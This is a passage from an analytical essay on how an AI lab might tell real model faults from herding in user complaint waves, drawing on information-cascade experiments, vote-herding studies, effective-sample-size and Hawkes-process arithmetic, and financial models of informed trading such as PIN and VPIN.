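The people who post first have far more influence than the rest. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues point out in their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) that the same four observations can lead a crowd to opposite conclusions if they arrive in a different order. If readers believe the first person is even slightly better informed than they are, the second person already copies the first, and everyone's verdict rests on a single observation. A post by a well-known developer could have this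 effect. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which made it harder for junior judges to defer to senior ones.

Banerjee shows that a group may do better if its first few members can't see anyone else's choice. A thumbs-down button works a little like this, because users can't see how many others have pressed it, although they may have read about the fault elsewhere.

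Complaint threads differ from the theory in ways that can make them more misleading. Users who find the model fine rarely post, so a reader who forgets about them will overestimate the evidence that the model got worse. Users who read the complaints also seem more likely to look again at an ambiguous answer and decide it was bad than to post that the model is broken after a perfectly good session. These second looks raise the rate of false alarms.

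Some economists have objected that herds disappear if people can choose any amount of something instead of only yes or no, because small differences in their choices reveal what they privately know. Chari and Kehoe (2002) reply in *On the Robustness of Herds* that herds return once people can also decide when to act. That setting is closer to a complaint thread, where users can post whenever they like or wait to see what others write.

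### What breaks a cascade

A cascade is fragile because little evidence supports it. In the example, everyone who posts "worse" knows that only two informative posts support that verdict. If someone publishes one good session that everyone can see, the net evidence for "worse" falls from two sessions to one. The next user who has a good session then has equal evidence on both sides and posts "fine". One public observation can therefore break a cascade of thousands, even though it is no more reliable than any single user's.

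Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional public information helps when private impressions are right 75% of the time. Without any public information, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public observation per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. A lab that publishes a few relevant test results during a wave of reports could therefore help a lot, if users trust the results.

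Someone who arrives later with better information can also break a cascade, and so can the mere suspicion that the facts have changed. In an example from the 2021 survey, the correct answer has a 10% chance of being redrawn at random after the hundredth person. Half of the redraws would give the same answer, so the correct answer changes only 5% of the time. Yet the crowd changes its answer more than 9% of the time, because the possibility of a change makes people consult their own information again. Similarly, opinion may swing when a lab announces a new version of a model, even if it performs exactly like the old one.

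The theory also implies that a thread of transcripts is better evidence than an equally long thread of opinions. If people can see one another's observations and not only their verdicts, the evidence keeps accumulating, and a large enough crowd reaches the right answer. However, the theory assumes that people share good and bad sessions alike, and users mostly post the bad ones.

Cascades are difficult to recognise outside a laboratory. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest one possible case among 84 corn growers in a New Mexico village. None grew a new hybrid in 1945, but 60% did by 1947 because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. Two years later only 3% still grew it, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. The early adopters may have copied one another, or each may have looked at the yields and later tasted the corn. A researcher would need to know what each grower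 privately knew to tell which happened.

### Experiments with urns

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt created such a setting in 1997. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and another held one light and two dark. The experimenters chose an urn without telling participants which one. Each participant privately drew a ball, put it back and guessed aloud which urn it came from, so later participants heard the earlier guesses but did not see the balls. A private draw pointed to the right urn two times in three, as in the example above.

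Cascades formed in most groups. Goeree and colleagues reanalysed 45 of the sequences, each with six people, and found that 64% contained a cascade that lasted to the end and another 27% contained one that broke. But when their own ball contradicted the cascade, people went against the crowd more than a quarter of the time, although in theory they never should. Hung and Plott later replicated the basic result in *Information Cascades* and extended the experiment to groups with other rewards, including rewards for conformity.

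Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree and colleagues ran a similar experiment with sequences of 20 or 40 people. Only 25 of the 322 sequences ended in one permanent cascade, though theory predicted that nearly all would. In the others, cascades formed and collapsed repeatedly, averaging between 3 and 7.5 per sequence depending on the set-up.

The collapses were informative, because in 84% of them the person who broke the cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct more than 21% of the time, whereas a correct cascade gave way to a wrong one less than 6% of the time, so later cascades were correct more often than earlier ones. If complaint threads work in the same way, the five-hundredth post still adds some evidence, though far less than an independent report would.

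Researchers disagree about whether the people in these experiments reasoned as the theory assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' choices much better than careful updating did. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated the experiment with 227 people and concluded that fewer than 10% could make the necessary deductions. If people rely on their own experience more than the theory assumes, their reports give a lab more independent evidence than the theory predicts.

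### Experiments with songs and votes

Salganik, Dodds and Watts studied copying in a more natural setting than an urn experiment, though one with no right answer, in their 2006 paper *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

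The eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, so they show how differently things can turn out from the same start. In all eight, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among the people who chose independently. Which songs succeeded also varied from world to world. The best songs, judged by the independent group's downloads, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Both the gap in popularity and the variation between worlds grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid.

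Many sites also sort posts by popularity, so luck probably helps decide which of several faults becomes widely known. A lab should therefore be slow to conclude that the fault with the most complaints is the worst. The comparison with songs is imperfect, because users can check for a bug, while liking a song is a matter of taste.

False information about popularity can also change what becomes popular. In a later experiment with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity shown for the songs, so that visitors saw the least popular ones at the top. The real popularity of most songs then moved towards the false popularity shown.

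In a 2013 study, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of a single vote on a real news site. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments a false initial up-vote or down-vote and left the others alone. MIT News reported that a false up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to approve of the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average. False down-votes also drew more down-votes, but other users added up-votes to correct them, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

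A vote might raise a comment's rating by attracting people who would have liked it anyway, or by changing people's minds. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could examine this because it observed the same users repeatedly. The false votes encouraged more people to vote, but the team found little evidence that these votes attracted a different kind of voter, so changes of opinion were at least part of the effect.

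The effect also depended on the subject, with positive herding in comments on politics, culture and business but not in those on information technology. Complaints about an AI model might therefore be less vulnerable to herding, although a thread that accuses a company of sabotage may resemble a political discussion more than an ordinary technical one.

A larger question is whether the results hold on other sites. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where many complaints about AI models appear. Their program gave randomly chosen posts and comments one upvote or downvote within an hour and checked the scores four days later.

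| What received the vote | Effect of one up-vote on the final score | Effect of one down-vote |
|---|---|---|
| Posts (93,019 in the experiment) | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Comments (96,486 in the experiment) | No clear increase | 37% lower |

Unlike the news site's users, the Reddit users did not cancel out the false down-votes. One likely reason is that Reddit ranks posts and comments by score, so an early down-vote also makes a comment harder to find. By default, it displayed only the top 200 comments in a thread. Herding can therefore hide informed reports as well as multiply noise. If a user posts a reproducible example of a fault and the first reader votes it down, engineers who read only the top of the thread may never see the most useful evidence in it.

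### When repetition makes a fault seem likelier

In the theory of information cascades, later copies of a report do not change a rational reader's belief. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a process in which repetition itself makes people more certain. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example (the availability heuristic). In an availability cascade, each mention of a risk makes examples easier to recall, so the risk seems more likely and more people mention it.

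Some people join in because they take other people's concern as information about the risk. Others want to protect their reputations, so they express a worry they don't feel or keep their doubts to themselves. In a thread claiming that a model has declined, for example, a satisfied user might stay silent to avoid being called naive or a company shill. The concern then looks more widely shared than it is.

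The screenshots of the old Fable 5 system card may have worked this way in November 2026. Anyone who had just seen them could easily imagine hidden sabotage, so Claude's next bad answer would look less like an ordinary mistake and more like something to report.

But public alarm is sometimes right. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. Many people exaggerated the danger of eating an apple, but the US Environmental Protection Agency had concluded that long-term exposure posed an unacceptable risk. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns to publicise a risk can benefit society. They propose giving officials more protection from sudden public demands and creating a public scientific database so that people depend less on popular beliefs.

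Evidence that people are repeating one another shows that the number of reports is inflated, but it doesn't show that the first reports were wrong. Even in the simple theory, if sessions mislead users one time in three, four cascades out of five are right. A lab will be tempted to dismiss complaints as a cascade. During the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026, a manager could have described the wave as an availability cascade, and some of it probably was, but the tool was still faulty.

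The availability heuristic also leads people to neglect risks that have no memorable examples. A model that gives slightly worse medical advice to a few people may do more harm than one that inserts Thai characters into an essay, but the Thai characters are more memorable and much easier to show in a screenshot.

### How many independent reports is a spike worth?

A lab can estimate how much copying reduces the value of its reports with a formula from survey statistics. If n reports all resemble one another to the same degree, the effective sample size is:

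**n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

The effective sample size is the number of independent reports that would give an equally precise average. It depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between any two reports. For n reports, it falls from n when ρ is 0 (the reports are independent) to 1 when ρ is 1 (they are perfect copies).

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures its random error. For n independent reports, that variance is one report's variance divided by n. Correlated reports tend to err in the same direction, so their errors cancel less. Correlation therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as dividing the number of reports by that factor.

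Suppose 500 people report on a model after reading the same thread, and the correlation between any two of their reports is 0.05, low enough that the two would look unrelated. The equivalent number of independent reports is 500 / (1 + 499 × 0.05), or about 19. Another 4,500 reports with the same correlation would raise that number by less than one.

| Number of reports | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.05 | Worth at ρ = 0.2 |
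|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 14 | 5 |
| 500 | 83 | 19 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 98 | 20 | 5 |

However many people report, their reports can never count as more than 1/ρ independent reports, where ρ is the correlation between them. Finding reports from separate groups helps much more than collecting additional reports from the same group. Suppose 500 reports came from ten communities that had no contact with one another, with 50 reports in each and a correlation of 0.2 within each community. Each community's reports would count as about 4.6 independent reports, for a total of about 46, compared with about 5 if all 500 came from one community.

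Estimating ρ is difficult because reports also agree when many users see the same real fault. If a lab estimated ρ from how similar the complaints were during a spike, it would mistake this agreement for copying and discount good evidence. ρ should measure the correlation between people's errors, which is the agreement that would remain if we already knew whether the model was faulty. A lab could get a rough value from past waves with a known cause, but it would have to assume that people copy one another about as much in the new wave.

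The formula is also meant for averages, such as the share of users who think a model has declined, so it doesn't give an exact correction for a count of complaints or a number by which to multiply the odds of a fault. It is most useful for testing how much a conclusion depends on ρ. If the case for a fault no longer holds when ρ rises from 0 to 0.05, the lab's evidence is still weak.

### What the timing of reports can show

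Times are easier to collect than correlations, since nearly every report has a timestamp. Statisticians use a self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, to describe events that make further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use such processes for earthquakes and their aftershocks. For reports, the process has this form:

**λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)**

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of reports at time t, and μ is the background rate of reports made for reasons unconnected with earlier ones. Each earlier report, made at time tᵢ, adds a boost φ that fades over time, and Σ sums these boosts. A viral post might have an effect for days, while a complaint that nobody reads has almost none.

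The branching ratio is the average number of further reports that one report directly triggers. Suppose the ratio is 0.8 and 100 people report independently. Their reports trigger 80 more, which trigger 64, then about 51, and so on. The total approaches 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500, so a spike of 500 reports at this ratio includes about 100 independent ones.

Small errors in the ratio can greatly change the estimated number of independent reports. At 0.5, the same 500 reports would trace back to 250 independent ones, and at 0.9, to only 50. At 1 or above, each report would lead to at least one more on average, and the wave could keep growing until no interested people were left.

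A statistical program can estimate the branching ratio from how strongly reports cluster in time, but copying isn't the only cause of clusters. Reports also cluster when Americans wake up, when a new version reaches more users, or when a fault gets worse. If the analyst assumes a constant background rate, the program will count all of these clusters as copying, and the estimate will be too high just when the model is failing. Records of who replied to or reposted whom would help, though they miss people who read a thread and complain elsewhere.

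The 100 independent reports are also not necessarily the informed ones. An independent report can be a false alarm, and a triggered report can contain real evidence, as when a user reads a complaint, runs a careful test and finds the same fault. The branching ratio therefore estimates how many reports people would have made without prompting from one another, not how many are true.

The shape of a peak can also hint at its cause. In *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function of a social system*, Riley Crane and Didier Sornette (2008) studied the daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos, hundreds of thousands of which had an unusual burst of attention. They distinguished bursts that start with an outside event from those that grow as people tell one another about a video. Web searches show the same contrast. Searches for "tsunami" jumped immediately after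 the Indian Ocean disaster of December 2004 and then fell, whereas searches for a Harry Potter film climbed before its release and declined at a similar pace afterward.

Attention rises suddenly after an outside event. It then collapses if people pass the news on only weakly, but fades slowly if they pass it on readily. Crane and Sornette found that the decline usually followed a power law, in which attention is proportional to 1/t^p, where t is the time since the peak. The exponent p was about 1.4, 0.6 or 0.2, depending on the class of response.

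| Cause of the burst | Rise | Share of views on the peak day | Attention on day 10 as a share of day 1 after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside event, little sharing | Sudden | Over 80% | About 4% |
| Outside event, much sharing | Sudden | 20% to 80% | About 25% |
| Mostly sharing | Gradual | Under 20% | About 63% |

The same numbers may not apply to complaints. Reporting a fault takes more effort than clicking on a video, and a lab can end a wave of complaints by fixing the fault. A fast decline might therefore mean that few people shared the story or that engineers solved the problem.

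Complaints about a real fault can build up gradually, so a slow rise doesn't show that a wave of reports is only a rumour. The Claude Code complaints built up over weeks in spring 2026 because three changes reached different users at different times. Complaints would also grow slowly if a lab released a faulty update to a few more users each day, even if no user read another's post.

A sudden rise in reports is just as ambiguous. It suggests an outside trigger, but that trigger may be a news story rather than a fault. Official warnings about medicines can also prompt extra reports, as can organised campaigns. The jump in negative reports about Claude on 29 August 2025 came from the routing fault, but a widely read article about Claude's decline, published that morning, could have produced the same jump.

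## Can models of informed trading separate knowledge from noise?

Timing alone rarely shows whether people complained because they saw a fault or because they had read about one. Stock orders are similarly hard to interpret, because someone who buys a share after learning something about the company places the same kind of order as someone who buys because it is payday. Since the 1980s, financial economists have built models to estimate how many orders come from people with private information. A lab might hope to use these models to estimate how many complaints come from users who saw a fault themselves.

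Some ideas from these models carry over. But the best-known measure, the probability of informed trading (PIN), tends to misclassify busy days as days with private information, which is the error a lab most needs to avoid during a spike.

### What a dealer learns from an order

A market maker is a dealer who is always willing to buy a share at one price, the bid, and sell it at a slightly higher price, the ask. Many customers trade because they need cash or have savings to invest, and the dealer profits from them through the gap between the two prices. Other customers know something the dealer doesn't, and the dealer loses money to them. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an early description of the business, in which a market maker survives only if the gains from uninformed customers exceed the losses to informed ones.

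In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) worked out what the dealer should learn from each order. In their example, a share is worth either $1 or $11. Insiders know which, while other customers are equally likely to buy or sell. Suppose both values are equally likely at first and one customer in five is an insider.

If the share is worth $11, the next customer has a 60% chance of buying, because all the insiders buy and so do half of the other 80% of customers. If it is worth $1, the insiders sell, and the chance of a purchase is 40%. A purchase is 1.5 times as likely if the share is worth $11, so after seeing one, the dealer should raise the probability of the higher value from 50% to 60%. This raises the share's expected value from $6 to $7.

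The dealer can work this out before anyone arrives, so the ask price is $7. At that price, the dealer loses $4 to each insider who buys and gains an average of $1 from each of the other buyers. The other buyers are four times as common, so the dealer breaks even. The same reasoning gives a bid of $5.

A second purchase would raise the probability of the higher value to 69%, while a sale would return it to 50%. In general:

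**odds of the higher value = starting odds × ((1 + a) / (1 − a))^(buys − sells)**

Here, a is the share of customers who are insiders. Only the difference between buys and sells matters. Three buys and no sells raise the probability to 77%, and so do 103 buys and 100 sells.

The dealer learns slowly when insiders are rare. With 20% insiders, buys must exceed sells by 12 before the dealer can be 99% sure that the share is worth $11, which takes 60 trades on average. With 10% insiders, the difference must reach 23, which takes about 230 trades. Halving the proportion of insiders nearly quadruples the number of trades needed.

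### How far an order moves the price

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, each customer trades one unit at a time. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, asked what happens when a single insider can choose how much to trade. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts, and the market makers see only everyone's combined net order. They set the price as follows:

**price = expected value + λ × net order, where λ = ½ × (σᵥ / σᵤ)**

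λ (lambda) is the price impact, the amount by which one extra share of net buying raises the price. It rises with σᵥ, the standard deviation of the share's value (how uncertain the value is), because the insider is then more likely to know something important. It falls with σᵤ, the standard deviation of the noise traders' net order, because there is then more random trading.

Suppose σᵥ is $10 and σᵤ is 1,000 shares. Then λ is half a cent per share, so a net order of 1,000 shares moves the price by $5. An insider who knows that the share is worth $10 more than expected will buy 1,000 shares. Buying more would reduce the insider's expected profit because it would raise the price of the whole order. On average the price rises by $5, half of the $10 difference.

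If random trading doubles, λ halves, so the insider can buy 2,000 shares before the price rises by the same $5. The extra noise hides the insider's orders, so the insider trades more, and the price is just as informative as before. With repeated rounds of trading, the insider spreads the orders out, and in the limit of continuous trading the price ends up reflecting everything the insider knows.

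### How PIN works

Both models assume that market makers already know how common informed trading is. PIN is an attempt to estimate that frequency from records of buys and sells. Easley, Kiefer, O'Hara and Paperman (1996) applied the method to shares with different trading volumes and found that informed trading was less likely in heavily traded shares.

The PIN model has four parameters:

- α (alpha) is the probability that private information arises on a given day.
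- δ (delta) is the probability that this information is bad news.
- μ (mu) is the average number of orders that informed traders place on a day with private information.
- ε (epsilon) is the average number of buy orders that uninformed traders place each day, and also the average number of their sell orders.

Informed traders place an average of α × μ orders a day, because they trade only when they have news. Uninformed traders place 2ε. The informed share of all orders is therefore:

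**PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)**

The parameter δ drops out because informed traders place the same number of orders whether the news is good or bad. Suppose α is 0.4, μ is 50 and ε is 100. Over 100 days, informed traders place 50 orders on each of 40 days, or 2,000. Uninformed traders place 200 a day, or 20,000. PIN is 2,000 / 22,000, or 9.1%, averaged over all days. On a day with news, informed traders place 50 of about 250 orders, or 20%, and on other days they place none.

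Nobody can see which days had private information, so the analyst has to infer it. The PIN model treats the daily counts as a mixture of three kinds of day. If good and bad news are equally likely, the example gives these averages:

| Kind of day | Share of days | Average buys | Average sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private news | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| Good news | 20% | 150 | 100 |
| Bad news | 20% | 100 | 150 |

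On each kind of day, buys and sells follow separate Poisson distributions, which describe the number of independent events that occur at a fixed average rate. A computer program searches for the parameter values that make a year of actual trades most probable. In theory, informed trading should show up as an imbalance between buys and sells, since uninformed buys and sells roughly cancel out.

### Why a busy day looks like an informed one

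Under the PIN model, a day with 160 buys and 160 sells counts as overwhelming evidence that someone had private information, even though the balanced orders give no sign of it.

To see why, compare a day of good news with a day of no news. The average number of sells is 100 on both, so the sells cancel out of the comparison. The likelihood ratio depends only on the number of buys, B:

**P(B buys if good news) / P(B buys if no news) = e⁻⁵⁰ × 1.5^B**

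The 160 buys favour good news over no news by a ratio of about 2.9 million, and by symmetry the 160 sells favour bad news over no news by the same ratio. Even after allowing for most days having no news, the odds are nearly two million to one that informed traders were active. Yet the same calculation gives even odds on whether their news was good or bad.

The day fits all three kinds very badly. A Poisson count with an average of 100 has a standard deviation of 10, so 160 is six standard deviations too high. Both counts are nearly impossible if there was no news, but only the sells are nearly impossible if there was good news. The calculation favors the explanation that fits less badly, so the analyst sees a probability close to 100%.

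The PIN model can also treat a lopsided day as one without news if trading is light. With 110 buys and 60 sells, the formula favours "no news" over "good news" by about 220 to one. Good news becomes the better explanation only above 123 buys, regardless of the number of sells.

Duarte, Hu and Young (2017), in *Does the PIN model mis-identify private information*, found the same problem in real data. They studied about 1,060 New York Stock Exchange shares a year from 1993 to 2012 and calculated the PIN model's probability of private information for each day. On about 85% of days from 2002 onwards, the median share's probability matched a crude rule that answers "yes" if trading volume is above its yearly average and "no" otherwise.

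They also simulated trading in which the PIN model was true. In the simulated data, the imbalance between buys and sells explained most of the variation in the calculated probabilities, and total volume added little. In the real data, volume accounted for about 65% of the variation that the two measures together explained. The model also fit the real data very poorly. By 2010, for the median share, it assigned about 90% of days a likelihood below one in ten billion.

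Company earnings announcements are the closest parallel to a complaint wave. Across 21,979 announcements, the average probability of private information rose from below 55% twenty days beforehand to above 80% on the day after, and it was still high weeks later, even though the earnings were public by then. People trade more after an announcement for many reasons, such as disagreeing about what it means, and Duarte and colleagues found that this extra volume explained almost all of the rise. A lab that applied PIN to complaints could likewise mistake volume for private information after a news story, when many people report a fault they have just read about.

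Back, Crotty and Li (2017) also note in *Identifying Information Asymmetry in Securities Markets* that Akay and colleagues found a higher PIN for US Treasury bills than for individual shares, even though inside information about Treasury bills must be rare.

### VPIN and the flash crash

PIN needs months of daily data, which is too slow for markets where computers trade many times a second. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, describe a faster version called VPIN. It divides trading into "buckets" of equal volume instead of days:

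**VPIN = average difference between buys and sells in a bucket / bucket size**

If a bucket holds 1,000 contracts and the difference averages 200, VPIN is 0.2. The standard version uses 50 buckets, each a fiftieth of an average day's volume, and updates the figure whenever a new bucket fills. Because every bucket is the same size, a busy day should produce more readings but not higher ones.

VPIN became well known because of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and quickly recovered. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, reported that VPIN for the main US stock-index futures contract had reached its highest level ever by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the crash began. They suggested that regulators and market makers could use VPIN as a warning. They had applied for a patent on it and disclosed a financial interest in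 it.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from the full record of trades and could not confirm the claim. In a later version of the paper, they report that VPIN reached its record only after the crash. Its level just before the crash was high, but it had been higher on 26 earlier days, about one a month.

They also found that VPIN still depended on how busy the market was, despite the equal buckets. The original method counted every trade within a minute as a buy if the price had risen and as a sell if it had fallen. Suppose a bucket holds 40,000 contracts. In a quiet market it might take ten minutes to fill, and if the price moves up and down at random, the rising and falling minutes partly cancel out, leaving an average imbalance of about 25%. In a busy market the same bucket might fill in one minute, so all 40,000 contracts count as buys or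 all count as sells. The imbalance is then 100%, and VPIN quadruples only because trading is faster.

In a 2014 rejoinder also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara called the criticism incorrect and wrote that their critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate". They had since replaced their original way of identifying buys and sells with one that splits each minute's volume between the two according to how far the price moved. They also wrote that VPIN had stayed above its 99th percentile for more than an hour before the crash.

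Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) replied in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* that they had also tested the new method and that it gave a worse warning, since VPIN had been higher on 49 earlier days than it was just before the crash. The new method also calculates imbalance from price movements, and large price movements tend to cluster, so high VPIN would be expected to precede large movements. Once they controlled for how much prices were already moving, VPIN did not improve forecasts.

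The critics have the stronger case. Their results cover both methods, and a comparison with simpler measures was the right test. The rejoinder cites independent studies that found high VPIN before volatile periods, but according to Andersen and Bondarenko none of them made that comparison.

The dispute also shows that a percentile can make an alarm seem rarer than it is. VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so readings in the top 1% can occur on more than one day in a hundred. Andersen and Bondarenko found that the newer version passed its 99th percentile on about eight days a year. Similarly, a lab that checks complaints every hour will have about 88 hours a year in the top 1%, even if its models never develop a fault.

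### Two repairs and a limit

One way to repair PIN is to stop treating extra volume as evidence of informed trading. Duarte and colleagues built a generalised version, GPIN, in which a day's expected volume can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to private information. GPIN's estimate of informed trading depends on the difference between buys and sells as a share of all trades.

In the running example, buys make up half of all trades on a day with no news and 60% (150 out of 250) on a day with good news. If only these proportions count, the likelihood ratio for good news against no news becomes 1.2^B × 0.8^S, where B is the number of buys and S is the number of sells. The two methods then give very different answers:

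| Buys | Sells | Imbalance as a share of volume | Probability of private news with PIN | With proportions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0.005% | 1% |
| 150 | 100 | 20% | 99.99% | 98% |
| 110 | 60 | 29% | 0.15% | 99.6% |
| 160 | 160 | 0% | Over 99.999% | 0.1% |

The two methods agree on the first two days, which fit the PIN model's assumptions. On the other two days, volume is unusual for reasons that PIN does not allow for, and only the second method gives a sensible answer.

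In 2008, Odders-White and Ready proposed another fix, which adds prices because later price changes help show whether orders contained information. If informed traders caused a day's buying, the price should keep rising overnight as their information becomes public. If the buying was only noise, the price should fall back.

Duarte and colleagues tested both repairs on 32,676 trades by company insiders who did not trade on a regular schedule. They used these trades because earlier research had found that they tend to predict company news. Both methods gave higher probabilities of private information on the day of the trade. But GPIN's estimates also jumped on some later days for no apparent reason, while estimates from the method that uses prices rose slightly before the trade and fell afterwards. The method that uses prices was also better at identifying price changes that would last. The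 comparison is only suggestive, because insider trades are a rough substitute for the days when people had private information.

Back and colleagues give a deeper reason for using prices. They show that buys and sells alone may not reveal how much private information there is, however well they are analysed. When market makers expect more informed trading, they make large orders more expensive. Insiders respond by trading less, which can cancel out the effect of their better information.

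Kyle's model gives a simple example of this. Earlier, an insider whose information was typically worth $10 a share traded about 1,000 shares, and each share traded moved the price by half a cent. If the information is typically worth $20 a share, each share traded moves the price by one cent. The insider still trades about 1,000 shares, because the larger price impact offsets the more valuable information. The orders would look identical in both cases, and only the price, which moves twice as far in the second, would differ.

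### From trades to complaints

All of this evidence comes from financial markets, and none of these papers tests its method on complaints about a product. Applying the models to user reports is therefore an argument by analogy. The closest equivalents would be:

| In a market | In user reports |
|---|---|
| Private information arises | The AI model develops a fault |
| Order from an informed trader | Informed report |
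| Order placed for unrelated reasons | Noise report |
| Sell | Thumbs-down or complaint |
| Buy | Thumbs-up or statement that the model works well |
| Trading volume | All ratings and reports, which grow with exposure and publicity |
| Price | A measurement of the model that does not come from the reports |

The last row is the hardest to fill. A lab's estimate of the probability of a fault resembles Glosten and Milgrom's price, since each report moves the estimate as each trade moves the price. But the lab can't check the reports against an estimate derived from them. It needs separate evidence, such as a test score or a pattern in its logs.

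Users also usually lose nothing by repeating a false rumour, whereas a trader who buys on one loses money. In a market, copying becomes more expensive as more people do it. The second buyer in Glosten and Milgrom's example pays $7.92 instead of $7, because the price already reflects what the first purchase revealed. Copying therefore brings no profit on average. An insider who knows that the share is worth only $1 can still profit by selling, so private information continues to reach the market. In a complaint thread, the five-hundredth post takes no more effort than the first and may even get more attention, so nothing comparable stops an information cascade.

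Noise also does more damage to user reports than to market prices. In Kyle's model, the insider trades more when there is more random trading, so the price stays equally informative. If the insider didn't respond when random trading doubled, orders would resolve a fifth of the uncertainty about the share's value instead of half. Users who have seen a real fault don't file twice as many reports just because a rumour has doubled the number from everyone else, so a lab's reports will probably become less informative in a similar way when a story goes viral.

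The most serious gap is that satisfied users rarely say anything. Suppose 90,000 of a model's 100,000 daily sessions go well and 10,000 go badly. If 0.1% of happy users press thumbs-up and 2% of unhappy users press thumbs-down, the lab receives 90 positive ratings and 200 negative ones, even though 90% of sessions went well. The lab can therefore learn little about quality from the ratio on a single day, although it might learn something from a change in that ratio.

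| What happens | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Negative imbalance as a share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 90 | 200 | 38% |
| Use of the model doubles | 180 | 400 | 38% |
| Twice as many sessions go badly | 80 | 400 | 67% |
| A news story makes unhappy users twice as likely to complain | 90 | 400 | 63% |

Thumbs-down ratings double in all three cases listed below the ordinary day. Dividing by volume correctly discounts the increase caused by growth in use, but it barely distinguishes a real fault from a news story that affects only unhappy users. The result can also point in the wrong direction if people enjoy the fault, as some may have enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery.

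Estimating PIN itself would be impractical. Duarte and colleagues required at least 200 days of data for each share and year, and assumed the parameters stayed the same throughout. A lab may replace or update its model several times in that period, and each new version could change how many faults there are and how readily people complain.

But a lab has some advantages over a market maker. It can read what a report says, ask the user for a transcript and try to reproduce the problem, while a market maker sees only anonymous orders that all look alike and can't ask customers why they are buying. Market makers also lose money to informed customers and protect themselves by widening the spread, which can drive customers away until trading stops. A lab benefits from informed reports, so it should make them as easy as possible to send.

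### Which ideas survive

The most useful idea is to compare complaints with total feedback instead of counting complaints alone. Ratings work best if the lab asks a random sample of users for them, which brings in people who would otherwise stay silent. For channels that receive only complaints, the lab can check whether one kind of complaint makes up an unusually large share, which is the idea behind disproportionality in drug safety. The lab also needs a reasonable number of reports to tell an imbalance from chance. If ten people rate a model and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, at least seven will give the same rating about a third of the time.

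Labs can also avoid PIN's central error by allowing for ordinary variation in volume. Suppose a lab usually receives 100 complaints a day, would expect 150 if the model had a fault, and one day receives 160. If complaints followed a Poisson distribution, this would favour a fault by nearly three million to one, as in the trading example. But complaints cluster, and the usual daily count might have a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10. A negative binomial distribution, which GPIN uses for total volume, can model this extra variation. If a fault raises the standard deviation roughly in proportion to the average, the same 160 complaints favour a fault by only about four to one. That would raise a prior probability of 10% to about 32%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to withdraw an update.

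*Cross-sectional Identification of Informed Trading* treats an imbalance as more likely to reflect information when trading is expensive, because people pay high costs only if they know something valuable. By analogy, a lab could give more weight to a report that took effort, such as one with a reproducible example. This is only a rough guide, since determined people also put effort into mistaken theories, and a user who has been harmed may have no time to write a careful report.

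The same paper compares each share with a benchmark security, which people trade for reasons other than private information about an individual company. A lab could similarly compare complaints about an updated model with complaints about an unchanged one. If both rise by the same proportion, publicity or growth is a likely explanation. The comparison fails if both models run on the same faulty servers or software, as several Claude models did in 2025.

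Finally, a lab needs to measure an outcome that does not depend on what users say. This follows from Back and colleagues' result, and it applies even more strongly to reports than to trades because people who file reports have no money at stake. The measurement also has to cover the part of the product users are complaining about, which Anthropic's check of its API in spring 2026 did not.

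## How do drug regulators find a signal among voluntary reports?

Drug regulators have spent decades checking whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports on a medicine. Clinical trials are often too small or too short to reveal rare or delayed side effects, so regulators also collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers once a medicine is on sale. Growth in use has little effect on a side effect's share of reports, and neither does publicity that raises every kind of complaint equally. Publicity about one side effect can inflate its share, however, so regulators treat an unusually large share only as a reason to investigate.

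### Reports without a denominator

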